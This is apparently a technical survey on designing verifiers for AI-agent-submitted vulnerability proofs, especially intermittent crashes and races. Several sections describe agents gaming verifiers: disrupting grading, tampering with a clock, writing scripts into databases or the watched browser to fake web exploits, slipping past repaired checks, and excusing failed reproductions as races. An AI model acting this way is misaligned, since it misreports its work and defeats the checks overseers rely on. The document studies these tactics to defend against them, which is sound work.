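### How close this comes to a faked crash

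One of Thaman's categories, "denial-of-evaluation", involves the same kinds of failure as a manufactured bug. An agent that expects a bad score tries to disrupt the grading, for example by causing a timeout, exhausting memory or crashing the harness. Thaman doesn't list this among the dominant kinds of cheating for any model, but the benchmark gives no credit when grading breaks down, so agents gained nothing by it. A bug verifier creates the opposite incentive because it rewards crashes and timeouts.

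*Mjolnir* (2026) describes a system of agents that look for vulnerabilities in firmware and chip designs. An agent writes its proof of vulnerability (PoV) as a test inside an editable copy of the project, so it could weaken a safety check and then demonstrate the resulting "bug". To prevent this, a gate compares the agent's claim with the agent's file changes. The gate can only lower the claim. It is a precaution and doesn't show that an agent has tried this trick. It would also miss a failure caused by starved resources, because adding load changes no file in the project.

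According to The Next Web, the security firm JFrog found that 54 of 55 vulnerability reports from one new GitHub account were fabricated. The proof code for the claimed flaws in the database SQLite ran without a crash. Any rerun rule would have rejected those reports, and nothing indicates that an agent wrote them to satisfy a verifier. They are therefore much weaker evidence about faked intermittent failures than o3's interference with a clock.

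### Why an agent might fake an intermittent failure

Training can teach a model to exploit what a verifier doesn't check. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, trained two identical models on logic puzzles that ask for a rule separating eastbound trains from westbound ones, such as "eastbound trains carry a red car". One verifier checked only whether the answer sorted the given trains correctly, so a bare list of the eastbound trains also passed. The other renamed the trains before checking, which made such a list useless. The model trained with the first verifier used these shortcuts more and more, while the model trained with the second hardly used them.

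A k-of-n rule has a similar gap because it counts failures without checking their cause. Faking a crash is harder than listing trains, though, because a model can write the list in one step but must interfere with a running program to fake the crash. Training can reinforce such interference only if the agent tries it at least occasionally.

Agents also took more shortcuts on harder tasks. Across all the models Helff and colleagues tested, 458 of 498 shortcuts occurred in the harder half of the difficulty levels, which agrees with Thaman's results. Demonstrating a genuine race honestly can take hundreds of runs, so an agent looking for races has more reason than most to take a shortcut.

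Blocking simpler cheats may also push agents towards subtler ones. Zeng and colleagues repaired the verifiers of 102 Terminal-Bench tasks over many rounds, using GPT-5.6-Luna both to attack the verifiers and to fix the weaknesses it found. Claude Opus 5, told to cheat, succeeded in 69.9% of attempts before the repairs and 12.1% afterwards. When it could read the verifier's code, it still succeeded in 63.1%. On one task, GPT-5.6-Luna found a new way past the verifier after each of several repairs. METR warns that punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

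An agent can also use intermittency to explain away a failed reproduction. Suppose a manufactured crash occurs in 26% of runs on the verifier's machine, which gives it an even chance of passing a 3-of-10 rule. An auditor later runs the PoV 20 times on a quiet machine and sees no crash. If the rate were still 26%, this would happen only 0.2% of the time, so the auditor has good reason to be suspicious. But the agent can reply that the bug is a race that needs a busy machine. The ksmbd race crashes in 0.4% of runs on a quiet machine, so 20 runs of it would also produce no crash 92% of the time. An agent that had claimed its bug crashes every time could not use this explanation.

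### Why it might not

An agent that can make a program fail at will has little reason to make it fail only sometimes. A k-of-n rule sets a minimum number of failures but no maximum, so failing in every run is the safest way to pass. Intermittency becomes useful only later, as an excuse when someone examines the bug and can't reproduce it. An agent trained only on the verifier's decision gains nothing from preparing that excuse.

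An agent would also find it difficult to maintain a chosen failure rate on someone else's machine. Suppose it arranges a timeout that occurs in 30% of runs in its own container. At that rate, the timeout would pass a 3-of-10 rule 62% of the time. If the verifier's machine is faster and the rate drops to 5%, the chance of passing falls to 1.2%. The agent may not learn why it failed. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment on decoy code, the server returned only whether an input had triggered a crash and how many distinct crashes the agent had found so far.

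Much of the cheating that Thaman and METR observed was simpler than this. Agents copied answers they found nearby, skipped steps or changed the scoring code. A bug-finding agent with similar opportunities would probably use them first. If it did interfere with resources, an intermittent failure would more likely come from clumsy interference than from a plan. A k-of-n rule would still credit some of these failures, while a 3-of-3 rule would reject most of them.

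Even the low unprompted rates of fabrication can make a substantial share of accepted bugs false, because accepted genuine races are also rare. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts to find a race. It finds a genuine one in 50 attempts, and a 3-of-10 rule accepts 31 of those. If the agent also manufactures a failure in ten attempts, or 1%, and the rule accepts nine of them, then nine of the 40 accepted bugs are false.

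### Honest mistakes with the same result

An agent can submit a spurious intermittent failure in good faith. If it compiles one program while testing another in a small container, the tested program may miss its deadlines, and the agent may report a hang. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often this mistake happens, but agents do make related ones.

*Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (2026) describes ReproCue, a system that writes PoVs for reported kernel bugs. On 50 known bugs from syzbot, it produced 38 crashes, four of which came from a different fault than the one it was trying to trigger. A verifier that checked only whether the kernel had crashed would have credited all 38 to the reported bugs. Those four crashes still came from faults in the kernel, so crediting them to the wrong bug is a milder error than blaming a program for a failure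 caused by a slow machine.

An honest agent's logs can also look suspicious. In one FuzzingBrain-Bench run that Sheng and colleagues describe, a model submitted the same input twice, 21 turns apart. The first time, all three crashes had the same signature and the benchmark counted a new bug. The second time, the crashes had two different signatures and the benchmark rejected the input. The input exhausts the stack, and the place where the program stops varies on its own, but an auditor might suspect the model of resubmitting an unreliable PoV until it passed.

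Even experienced evaluators find some cases hard to classify. In one of METR's tasks, agents often wrongly assumed that the answers were available and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as reward hacking but acknowledged that it may not be cheating, since there were no answers to read.

Environmental failures may well be more common than ones agents manufacture. In Anthropic's test of Terminal-Bench, infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of tasks under strict resource limits, while Thaman found no cheating by the two newest Claude models on standard tasks. The two figures come from different tasks, so the comparison is rough. Still, treating every spurious crash as an attempt to cheat would probably overstate how often agents cheat.

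## Replaying the evidence in a clean environment

A verifier that can remove an agent's influence over the test doesn't need to judge the agent's honesty. In clean-environment replication, the verifier builds a fresh copy of the target in an environment the agent can't reach and copies over only the PoV. Any added load, leftover files or edited source code stay in the agent's workspace. If the agent's own compiler job made a library miss its deadline, the failure should disappear, whether the agent arranged this or overlooked it.

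This removes only the influences that stay behind, so much depends on what the verifier accepts as a PoV.

### What the agent may submit

The narrowest option is to accept only a file of input bytes, as in the AI Cyber Challenge. The agent then runs no code during the test, but it can still exploit a mistake in the harness, and its other jobs can disturb the runs if they share the verifier's hardware. A single file also can't demonstrate a bug that needs two connections, such as the ksmbd race.

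A script can open several connections, wait for replies and try again, but it can also create load while the verifier is measuring. The harm depends on where the script runs. On the target's own machine, it can use up memory or processor time directly. On a separate machine with only a network connection, it can still flood the target with requests, but the verifier can count them and apply an input budget like STAC's.

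The broadest option is an image of the agent's whole machine. It preserves any unusual state the bug needs, but also every modified file, resource limit and background job, so the verifier learns little about the target if the failure recurs there.

| What crosses over | Bugs it can demonstrate | Tampering it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Input bytes | Bugs that one file or message triggers | Use of a fault in the harness; load from other jobs on shared hardware |
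| Script with network access only | Also races between clients and attacks in several steps | Also overload through permitted requests |
| Script on the target's machine | Also bugs that depend on local files or processes | Also direct use of memory, disk and processor time; changes to the target's files |
| Machine image | Also bugs that depend on rare accumulated state | Nearly anything the agent could do in its own workspace |

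*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) covers 25 software systems with 40 vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards. An agent looking for a new vulnerability submits an exploit script, which the evaluator runs in a container separate from the agent's. The agent never has access to the evaluator's checks of server and database health.

An exploit can earn credit by breaking one of those checks, for example by making the server unavailable, so this method needs a traffic limit. Otherwise, the exploit must succeed on the current version of the system and fail on at least one repaired version. The script itself reports success or failure, so an unreliable script makes the comparison unreliable.

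The comparison also works best for bugs that behave the same way every time. If a script succeeds at random in 30% of runs on either version, and is run once on each, it will succeed on the current version and fail on the repaired one 21% of the time. It would then get credit for a vulnerability it never triggered.

### Faked web vulnerabilities

*RECEIPT* (Lyu, Shieh and colleagues, 2026), a study at the University of California, Berkeley, provides the best evidence on how much each restriction contributes. It covers cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker plant a script in a web application so that it runs in another user's browser. The agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, had the application's source code, a command line on the server and the passwords of all the test accounts. Its prompt was to find vulnerabilities and included no instruction to cheat.

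A simple verifier opens the page in a browser and checks whether the script runs. In a preliminary study, the agent satisfied such a verifier without a real vulnerability in three ways:

- It contaminated the application's data or source code, for example by writing the script straight into the database. An outside attacker has no such access.
- It injected the script into the browser that the verifier was watching, so the application played no part.
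- It used the wrong roles. For example, an administrator whom the application allows to write HTML might add a script to a page, or a user might attack only their own browser.

RECEIPT, the verifier that Lyu and colleagues built in response, keeps two copies of each application. The agent explores one copy freely. For each submission, RECEIPT restores the other copy from a fresh snapshot. Any data the attack needs must enter that copy through the application's web interface during the replay.

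The PoV has two parts. The attacker's part is a script that may contain any code, but it runs in a separate container and can only send web requests. It has to be a script because some attacks depend on the application's replies. In one, the attacker first uploads a harmless file to learn where the application stores attachments. The victim's part is a web address and a list of ordinary actions, such as clicking or filling in a field. The agent can't put code in this part, so it can't use it to inject a script into the victim's browser.

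RECEIPT then assigns the roles, which it took from the application's security documentation and fixed before the search began. RECEIPT itself logs the victim in and changes the passwords of all accounts with more privileges than the attacker, so any that the agent learned while exploring no longer work. Finally, it gives the attacker's script a random single-use token. The finding counts only if a script in the victim's browser calls a particular function with that token.

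To measure the effect of these restrictions, Lyu and colleagues ran the agent on 27 applications and added one restriction at a time.

| Verifier | Reports | Real | False | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent judges its own work | 11 | 5 | 6 | 45% |
| Browser check | 111 | 10 | 101 | 9% |
| Browser check and isolation | 67 | 13 | 54 | 19% |
| The same, with a constrained PoV | 32 | 14 | 18 | 44% |
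| The same, with enforced roles | 14 | 14 | 0 | 100% |

Precision, the share of reports that are real, fell when the browser check replaced the agent's own judgement, even though the check is more objective. When the agent judged its own work, it often mistook weak evidence for success and stopped early. The browser check rejected those mistakes, so the agent kept working and found twice as many real vulnerabilities. But the agent also often changed the database or files on the server to make the check succeed, and false reports rose from 6 to 101.

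Isolation made those changes useless, but four out of five accepted reports were still false. A fresh copy of the application does not protect against a PoV that injects its own script into the browser or acts as an administrator. A designer who only moves the reruns to a clean machine should therefore expect many accepted reports to still be false.

The order of the rows matters because each restriction only had to deal with the false reports that the earlier ones had missed. The experiment therefore can't show how effective enforced roles would be without isolation. Each row also comes from a new search by the agent, so part of each change may be due to chance. Other models may cheat in different proportions.

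All 14 reports were correct, but with so few reports the true error rate could still be as high as about 19%. In a larger test on 50 applications, including these 27, all 30 accepted findings were real, which lowers the limit to about 10%. Lyu and colleagues report that 24 of the 30 were previously unknown and that maintainers have acknowledged 12.

The restrictions don't seem to have excluded many real findings, since the number of real vulnerabilities rose slightly down the table. But RECEIPT still misses many. It confirmed the known vulnerability in 36% of 45 older versions. Lyu and colleagues attribute the misses to the agent, which either overlooked the flaw or failed to write a PoV that RECEIPT would accept. In the second case, the strict format may be partly responsible.

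### From web scripts to intermittent crashes

RECEIPT gives the same verdict each time it replays a PoV on the same snapshot with the same roles, so one replay is enough. An intermittent crash needs many replays, and the designer has to decide how often to restore the environment. Restoring it before every run removes leftover files and makes the runs more nearly independent, as the k-of-n formula assumes. But if restoring takes 20 seconds and a run takes one, the 748 runs for the ksmbd race take more than four hours instead of 12 minutes. Restoring once every ten runs reduces this to about 37 minutes, and the verifier then treats each group of ten as one session when it tests for dependence between runs. Lyu and colleagues save time by keeping a pool of fresh copies ready.

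The systemd bug from the AI Cyber Challenge causes a crash only on the second execution, so starting fresh before every run would hide it if each run executed the input only once. To prevent this, the PoV format can let the submitter state how many times to execute the input within one run. The first execution is then part of the evidence, and only its effects carry over to the second.

Load is harder to isolate than files. RECEIPT runs each copy of an application in its own container. That is enough for web scripts, because a slow server doesn't make a script run in the wrong browser. But containers on one machine share processors, disk and memory, so a job in the agent's container can still cause a timeout in the verifier's.

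The roles carry over well because giving the attacker's script only the access a real attacker would have directly tests the attacker clause of the definition. If a remote script triggers a race in a file server, we know that a client can trigger it, which we would not know if the script had administrator rights.

A plain crash has no equivalent of the single-use token. Nothing in a killed process or an expired time limit ties it to the submitted input, so the verifier still has to determine whether its own machine caused the failure.

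### Load that the verifier controls

The verifier can limit such doubts by reserving processor time and memory for each run, preferably on hardware that runs none of the agent's other jobs. It should also record what each run used. It should publish both the guaranteed memory and the limit at which a run is killed, as Anthropic recommends for benchmarks, so that others can repeat its runs.

Anthropic also noticed that agents' success rates varied with the time of day, although it didn't measure the effect. It suspects that delays in the service running the model were the cause. Replaying a PoV doesn't involve a model, but the load on a shared disk or network can also vary with the time of day, so spreading the runs over several days is a sensible precaution.

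Some races rarely occur on a quiet machine, so the verifier should add load itself to reproduce them. It can publish a few fixed load profiles before the search begins, for example four competing processes on a machine with four processors and 2 GB of free memory. The submitter chooses one profile, and the verifier applies it the same way to every submission that uses it. The agent's own load generator stays in the agent's workspace.

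Suppose one profile reproduces the busy machine on which the ksmbd race fails in 10.4% of runs. A rule that requires three failures in 59 runs would then accept the race 95% of the time, compared with about 0.2% on the quiet machine. An honest agent therefore has good reason to name the profile.

A fixed profile stops the agent from adjusting the load until a sound program fails at a convenient rate, but it doesn't prevent environmental failures. The JavaScript sandbox test that failed in 27% of runs on a tenth of a processor would meet the 3-of-59 rule almost every time under a profile that harsh. The profiles therefore have to stay within the conditions the target is meant to withstand, and harmless inputs should pass under them.

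A real race may also need a kind of pressure that no profile supplies, such as a disk that stalls at irregular intervals. The verifier can add a profile for it, as long as it tests the new profile on other submissions and harmless inputs before crediting anyone.

### Running a program the same way every time

The verifier can instead isolate the program from variation in the machine. *Reproducible Containers* (Navarro Leija, Shiptoski et al., 2020) describes DetTrace, a container in which the result of a run depends only on the initial files and the configuration. DetTrace intercepts the program's requests to the operating system. When the program requests the time, DetTrace returns a value based on the number of earlier time requests. It also supplies random numbers from a generator with a fixed starting value (a seed) and runs the threads of a process one at a time in a repeatable order.

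The program in the earlier example had 200 milliseconds to answer a request, and it missed that deadline in 20% of cases when running on a tenth of a processor. If it measures the deadline by reading the clock, a slow machine can't affect the outcome in DetTrace, because the clock advances when the program reads it, not as real time passes. The program therefore misses the deadline in every run or in none.

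Navarro Leija and colleagues tested DetTrace by building Debian software packages twice under deliberately different conditions. Of 15,761 packages, 12,130 completed in DetTrace, and the two builds of each were identical. Builds took an average of 3.49 times as long in DetTrace. The other packages timed out or used features that DetTrace doesn't support, such as network sockets and threads that wait by checking a value in a loop. Nearly all servers need network sockets, so DetTrace can't run them.

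A spurious failure can still be repeatable. DetTrace makes timers expire immediately, so a program that sets a timer to abort itself if it hangs would presumably abort in every run. That failure would pass a 100-of-100 rule although the program has no defect. DetTrace also can't prevent every intermittent failure, since a run can still crash when the real disk is full. And repeating a single thread order may never trigger a race.

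Hermit, a later system based on the same work, lets the tester vary the order in which threads run. According to Meta (2022), the tester passes it a seed that determines this order, and the same seed always gives the same run. A verifier could therefore test n seeds instead of making n runs on a machine whose behaviour it can't control.

Suppose a program outside the kernel had the same race as ksmbd. If each seed picked one of the six possible sequences with equal probability, 17 seeds would give a 95% chance of finding the one that causes the error. The same chance would take 748 runs on the quiet machine. Real programs have many more sequences, so the gain will usually be smaller. But once a seed fails, it fails every time, and the agent can submit it along with the input. Hermit can also compare failing and passing schedules to find the two events whose order matters, which helps to establish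 the cause.

A failing seed can show that a harmful order exists, but the share of seeds that fail is not the same as p, the failure rate on an ordinary machine. To check a claim that an attacker will succeed within a thousand attempts, the verifier still has to measure p under ordinary scheduling.

Meta reports that Hermit ran more than 90% of the test programs, but Hermit guarantees identical runs only for programs without external network connections. According to a GitHub discussion, Hermit needs access to the processor's hardware counters, won't work in Docker, the most common container software, and is dormant as a project. A designer who wanted to use it would therefore probably have to maintain it.

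### Recording a failure when it happens

Record-and-replay tools let the program's timing vary and record what happened. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) explains how one such tool, rr, works. It records everything that enters a group of processes from outside, chiefly the results of system calls. It runs one thread at a time and records when it switches between threads. It identifies the exact point of each switch by the contents of the processor's registers and a hardware count of the conditional branches the program has executed. During replay, rr executes the same instructions and supplies the recorded results at the same points.

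A verifier can record all its runs and keep only those that fail. Recording slowed four of the five workloads in the study by factors of 1.5 to 1.8, so 748 runs that normally last one second would take about 19 to 22 minutes to record. The fifth workload, a software build that used many processes in parallel, took almost eight times as long as it did without recording. An auditor can replay the recording of a rare crash as often as necessary and inspect the memory at each step. *OmniLink* (2026), a study of tools for checking concurrent systems, reports using rr in this way on all the systems it evaluated.

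The exception in both studies is a class of bugs that depend on changes to memory reaching different processor cores in different orders. These bugs never occur under rr because it runs only one thread at a time. Other races can still occur, but perhaps at a different rate, so 748 recorded runs without a crash don't rule out a race that crashes the program once in 250 ordinary runs.

The verifier has to make the recording itself, because a recording from the agent's machine includes that machine's clock readings and refused memory requests, and replay supplies them again. A timeout that the agent caused by starving the target of resources would recur in every replay on any machine, so it would pass every k-of-n rule. O'Callahan and colleagues also assume that the recorded program won't try to subvert rr, and they describe a way a malicious program could escape its sandbox. A verifier that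 records untrusted PoVs should therefore run rr inside a disposable virtual machine.

All three tools work on ordinary programs and don't control the kernel, so none of them can replay the ksmbd race. Replaying it requires a deterministic hypervisor, which makes a whole virtual machine repeatable, including the kernel. The FreeBSD Foundation's *Antithesis Pioneering Deterministic Hypervisors with FreeBSD and Bhyve* describes a commercial one that runs containers in a single virtual machine.

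Such systems are hard to build without losing bugs. Brink (2026) tried a simple design that delivers timer interrupts, which prompt the kernel to switch between threads, only when the virtual machine pauses anyway. This delayed interrupts by up to about 0.2 seconds of virtual time. The vulnerable gap in the ksmbd example lasts 5 microseconds, and a switch that can happen only during those pauses may never fall inside it. Brink concludes that a hypervisor needs a more precise mechanism, partly because imprecise timing could lead testers to miss bugs.

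### Evidence that exhaustion can't produce

The verifier can also plant a random secret where an attacker should have no access, then credit the PoV only if it retrieves the secret. In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, Dolan-Gavitt describes how the security company XBOW does this. To test whether an agent can read a server's files, XBOW puts the secret in a file outside the folders that the server publishes. For database attacks, it puts the secret in the database. Ordinary code then compares the agent's answer with the secret, so no language model has to judge the claim.

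An overloaded server may hang or crash, but a shortage of memory won't make it print a secret. Chance machine failures therefore don't count as successes, and the verifier can run as many attempts as it has time for. If a race lets an attacker read the secret in 0.4% of attempts, a rule that requires at least one success in 748 attempts will accept the report 95% of the time. The agent also has a negligible chance of guessing the secret, even with a billion guesses, because a typical random identifier contains 122 random bits.

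Planted secrets also help detect honest mistakes. Dolan-Gavitt describes an agent that believed it had read a server's password file, but a quoting error in its command had made it read the one on its own machine. Such a mistake is easy to miss because password files look much alike, whereas a planted secret exists only on the target. The verifier should change the secret before every run, as RECEIPT does with its token, because otherwise one lucky or improper retrieval would make all later ones worthless as evidence.

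A retrieved secret still doesn't prove that the target has a defect. Dolan-Gavitt mentions software for home storage devices that deliberately lets its users read any file on the server. Agents also "solved" many targets by logging in as administrator with a default password the testers had forgotten to change. The conditions and attacker clauses still apply in such cases.

The checking code can also have faults. One of XBOW's validators for cross-site scripting didn't check what kind of web address it was opening, so an agent could pass it with an address that itself contained the script. Another disabled the browser rule that keeps one site's scripts away from another site's pages, and an agent exploited that too. Dolan-Gavitt considers planted secrets fairly robust against this kind of cheating, but finds checks that work without the target's cooperation harder to secure.

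This method's greatest drawback is that it excludes many bugs. It suits flaws that disclose information or let an attacker run commands. Hangs, deadlocks and memory leaks disclose nothing, so nearly half of the bugs that Yang and colleagues found could never qualify. To retrieve a secret through a buffer overflow, an agent would have to turn a crash into a working exploit, which is much harder and sometimes impossible. A verifier that accepted only secrets would train agents to ignore most of the failures that make intermittent bugs difficult to judge. It makes more sense to give extra credit for a retrieved secret and to accept crashes under stricter conditions.

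Some timing evidence can be almost as strong as a secret. When an agent claims it can run commands in a database, XBOW asks for two requests, one that makes the database pause for one second and one that makes it pause for five, and measures the difference itself. A busy machine might produce a four-second difference by accident. If the verifier ran three tests and picked a random whole number of seconds from one to ten for each, a delay unrelated to the request would match all three at most about once in a thousand attempts. This method works only if the attacker can set the length of the delay, which few races allow.

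### Bugs that need a particular machine

A real bug can fail to appear in a clean environment. Some race conditions need many processor cores, some memory errors need a certain version of a library, and some kernel crashes need state that builds up over days. A verifier that tests everything on one standard machine will reject these bugs, even though the agent may be right that the bug "only happens here".

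The submitter can provide a declared environment, a description that the verifier uses to rebuild the conditions for the bug. It lists the processor type and number of cores, the memory, the operating system and library versions, the settings, and the steps that create any necessary data. The verifier gets each component from its official source and takes nothing from the agent's machine. If the bug depends on an old library, the verifier installs that library itself, so the test never uses a copy that the agent has modified.

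Lyu and colleagues package their test applications in a similar way. One script downloads the source code at a fixed version, another builds and starts the application, and others create the accounts. Zhang and colleagues did the same kind of packaging for BountyBench and describe it as heavily labour-intensive, because bug reports often leave out steps. An agent that submits a finding can do much of this work, and a report that omits a necessary condition will then fail on the verifier's machine instead of wasting a maintainer's time.

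The agent can also exploit its choice of each item in the declaration, because trying one environment after another improves its chance of acceptance just as repeated submission does. The verifier should therefore make the agent commit to one environment, or count every environment it tries as a separate submission. It should also check the declaration against the conditions that the target is meant to withstand. For example, a tenth of a processor is an unreasonable allocation for a database, even if the agent declares it.

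Accumulated state is the hardest item to rebuild. If the agent can list the steps that produce it, the verifier can repeat them through the interfaces available to an attacker or an ordinary user. If the agent only has a machine on which the crash happens, the verifier can start from its disk image and replace parts one by one with clean copies until the crash stops. This can reveal what the crash depends on, but if the crash occurs in one run out of 250, testing each replacement takes hundreds of runs.

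A verifier won't always have the hardware needed to reproduce a bug, such as a rare processor or a large cluster. In that case it should record the finding as unconfirmed and pass it to the maintainers without credit or penalty, since its failure to reproduce the bug is only weak evidence that the bug isn't real.

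## Requiring a root cause

A clean environment removes many false causes of a failure but doesn't identify the true one, so the verifier can ask the submitter to identify it. A root-cause claim specifies the faulty code and the order of events that makes it fail. For the ksmbd race, the claim would be that one thread looks up a session and later writes to it without a lock, and that the server crashes if another thread removes and frees the session in between. "The server has a memory problem under load" is not a root-cause claim, because hardly any test result could contradict it.

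An agent can write a plausible explanation as easily as a plausible bug report, so the explanation alone is weak evidence of a bug. It becomes useful when it implies predictions that the verifier can test without the agent's help.

### Three predictions

If the claim is right, forcing the claimed order of events should raise the failure rate from p to nearly 1. For the ksmbd race, the verifier builds a copy of the server in which thread A waits after its lookup until thread B has freed the session. The race should crash this copy every time, so ten forced runs are enough. An unrelated failure that occurs in 10% of runs would appear in all ten only once in ten billion attempts. The verifier should also make thread A wait just as long without letting thread B free the session. If the crashes stop, the order caused them, not the delay.

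A minimal fix to the code named as the root cause should also remove the failure under the same input and load. Such a fix is usually small. In CyberGym, the median patch changes seven lines in one file, although the largest changes 3,456 lines, according to Wang and colleagues. Those patches fix memory errors, and a race may need a larger fix.

Finally, the crash signature should match the claim. For a use after free, a correct claim predicts which function the sanitizer will report as freeing the memory and which as accessing it afterward. The program may crash outside the faulty code, as the GPAC bug showed, so the claim has to explain how the faulty code causes the crash.

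The program that misses a 200-millisecond deadline in 20% of requests does so because it has only a tenth of a processor. An agent might blame a race condition that doesn't exist, or it might correctly report that the deadline expires before the program finishes.

| Test | Use-after-free race | Timeout blamed on a race | Timeout reported as a missed deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force the named order | Failure rate rises to nearly 100% | No failures on a machine with enough processor time | Failure rate rises to 100% |
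| Fix the named code, same load | Failures stop | Failures continue at about 20% | A longer deadline stops them |
| Compare the signature | Matches the access and the free | No sanitizer report | No sanitizer report |

The last column shows a limit of the first two tests. Forcing the deadline to expire makes the program give up every time. Raising the deadline to 250 milliseconds also removes every failure, since the slowest request takes 210 milliseconds. But if the program gets only a twentieth of a processor, every request takes more than 400 milliseconds and the failures return. The lock in ksmbd doesn't depend on processor speed in this way.

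So the agent has correctly identified the cause of the timeout but has not shown that the program has a defect. Whether there is a defect still depends on the conditions clause.

### Finding and forcing the order

Someone must find the harmful order before the verifier can force it. Race detectors look for cases where two threads access the same memory, at least one of them changes it, and nothing in the program determines which goes first. ThreadSanitizer, which compilers can build into ordinary programs, does this by tracking memory accesses and the locks and signals that order the threads' operations.

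ThreadSanitizer can detect a race without a crash. Only one of the six possible sequences in the ksmbd example causes the error, but thread A finds the session and writes to it in three. In an ordinary program with the same race, ThreadSanitizer could report all three, provided no other lock happened to order the two threads in that run. A shortage of processor time doesn't normally produce such a report in a correct program, so the report supports a claim of a race even if the machine was busy.

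The Linux kernel has its own race detector, KCSAN, which pauses a thread just before a sampled memory access and checks whether another thread touches the same memory during the pause. If KCSAN paused thread A for 80 microseconds before its write, thread B would free the session during the pause in about 8% of runs on the quiet machine, whereas the crash occurs in 0.4%. KCSAN will still miss the race when it samples other accesses instead.

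A race detector's report isn't a complete root-cause claim, because the race it identifies may do little harm, as when two threads update a rough visitor count without synchronization. A detector can also miss a serious race. If a program holds a lock during every access but releases it between checking a value and relying on it, the detector may report nothing.

Controlled scheduling can find such errors because it tries different orders and checks for the failure itself. CHESS, a tool from Microsoft Research, takes over the scheduling of a program's threads and works through the possible orders one by one. Two threads of 1,000 steps each can interleave in about 2 × 10⁶⁰⁰ ways, far too many to try, so CHESS starts with orders that interrupt a running thread only a few times. Only 2,000 orders have at most one interruption. These include the order that causes the ksmbd crash, which needs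 only one interruption of thread A, between its lookup and its write. When an order fails, CHESS can repeat it.

Probabilistic concurrency testing chooses orders at random but comes with a guarantee. It gives each thread a random priority and always runs the highest-priority thread that is able to continue. At d − 1 randomly chosen steps, it lowers the priority of the running thread. If a program has n threads and takes k steps in total, and a bug requires d conditions on the order of events, the chance of triggering the bug in one run is at least

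1 / (n × kᵈ⁻¹).

The ksmbd race has two conditions: the lookup must come before the removal, and the free must come before the write. For a program with two threads and 1,000 steps in total, each run has at least a one in 2,000 chance of a crash, so about 6,000 runs give a 95% chance of seeing one. The true chance per run is often much higher. If 100 of the steps fall between thread A's lookup and its write, a run crashes when A starts with the higher priority and loses it during those steps. This happens 5% of the time, so 59 runs are enough for the same 95% chance.

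Because of this bound, a verifier can treat 6,000 runs without a crash under this scheduler as good evidence against the claimed order, however fast the machine is. On an ordinary machine, the same result may only mean that the machine was too lightly loaded to trigger the bug. The guarantee weakens quickly for more complicated bugs, falling to one in two million for a bug with three conditions.

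AURORA is a tool for investigating crashes whose cause is unknown. It takes one crashing input and uses a fuzzer to generate many variants, some of which also crash the program. It records the program's execution on each variant and looks for simple conditions that hold in the crashing runs but not in the others, such as a register containing an unusually small value at a particular instruction. It then gives an analyst a ranked list of these conditions.

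This comparison is less reliable when failures depend on chance. Suppose 1,000 variants create a harmful condition, another 1,000 don't, and the condition leads to a crash in 10% of runs. If each variant runs once, the condition holds in all 100 crashing runs but also in 900 of the 1,900 other runs (47%), so it may rank below a condition that only coincidentally correlates with the crashes. Comparing failing and passing runs of the same input would work better, if the recordings include the order in which threads ran.

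A condition that correlates perfectly with failure can still not be the root cause. On a starved machine, this kind of analysis would find that the failing runs waited longer, but wouldn't explain why. If the recordings contain only the program's own instructions, the kernel's throttling can't appear on the list of conditions. The verifier should treat these conditions as hypotheses and test them by forcing the order or applying a fix.

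### Before and after a fix

CyberGym (Wang et al.) applies the second of the three tests by requiring a crash before the developers' patch and none after it. This works well for a failure that occurs every time. If a failure is unrelated to the patch and occurs with probability p on either version, it passes one such pair of runs with probability p(1 − p), which reaches a maximum of 25% when p is 50%.

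Requiring three crashes before the patch and three clean runs afterward cuts the maximum to 1/64, or 1.6%. This requirement also rejects most genuine races, even if the patch fixes them completely.

| Failure rate p | Unrelated failure, one run on each version | Unrelated failure, three runs on each version | Repaired race, three runs on each version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 0.07% | 0.1% |
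| 30% | 21% | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 25% | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 9% | 0.07% | 73% |

An earlier version of the benchmark was more likely to accept chance failures. In that version, Wang and colleagues also counted a crash after the patch as a success, regardless of what happened before the patch, because it might reveal another bug. An unrelated intermittent failure would therefore count as a success unless both runs passed, so one with a 50% failure rate would be accepted 75% of the time. Either version is fairly safe for CyberGym because only sanitizer crashes count and an overloaded machine rarely causes those, but the same test would be riskier if applied to timeouts.

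A better test for intermittent failures runs each version many times, in random order. Suppose the verifier runs the ksmbd race 100 times on each version on the busy machine, and sees ten crashes without the patch and none with it. If the patch had no effect, the ten crashes would be equally likely to fall on any of the 200 runs, and the chance that all ten would fall on the unpatched version is about 0.08%. The failure rate doesn't have to be constant for this calculation to hold, because the random order makes a busy hour as likely to affect one version as the other. But each run must start in a fresh environment, so that a run of one version can't affect the next run of the other.

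The test also depends on having the right patch. Wang and colleagues identified each patch by a binary search through a day's changes for the first version on which the known PoV no longer crashed. If a bug is intermittent, a single run that happens not to crash can lead the search to the wrong change. For example, if the fix is the last of 16 changes, the search tests four versions that still have the bug. A PoV that crashes in 90% of runs would crash all four only 66% of the time, and otherwise the search would settle on a change that didn't fix the bug.

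Even the right patch may be incomplete. Wang and colleagues found 18 cases in which an agent's PoV still triggered the original bug after the patch. They compared the sanitizer reports from before and after the patch, inspected the most similar ones by hand, and replaced the patched versions with later, fully repaired ones. Without those replacements, the test would have rejected PoVs that demonstrated the right bug.

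A new bug has no patch, but the verifier can sometimes compare the target with an older version from before the bug appeared. Some challenges in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge worked this way. Teams received a program and a change to it, and a crash counted only if it became possible after the change (AIxCC, 2025). The same arithmetic applies, so this comparison also needs repeated runs if the failure is intermittent. It is of little use for a flaw like the 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, because a version without the flaw would differ in too many other ways.

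### Fixes that hide the failure

A submitter's fix may remove the crash without repairing the defect. DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) gives the example of a program that frees the same memory twice. Deleting every call that frees memory stops the error, but DARPA considered this against the spirit of the competition. Never freeing sessions would likewise prevent the use-after-free in the ksmbd race, but the server would leak memory until it ran out. The guide also prohibited patches that disable the sanitizer's checks or move the faulty code to a separate process to avoid detection.

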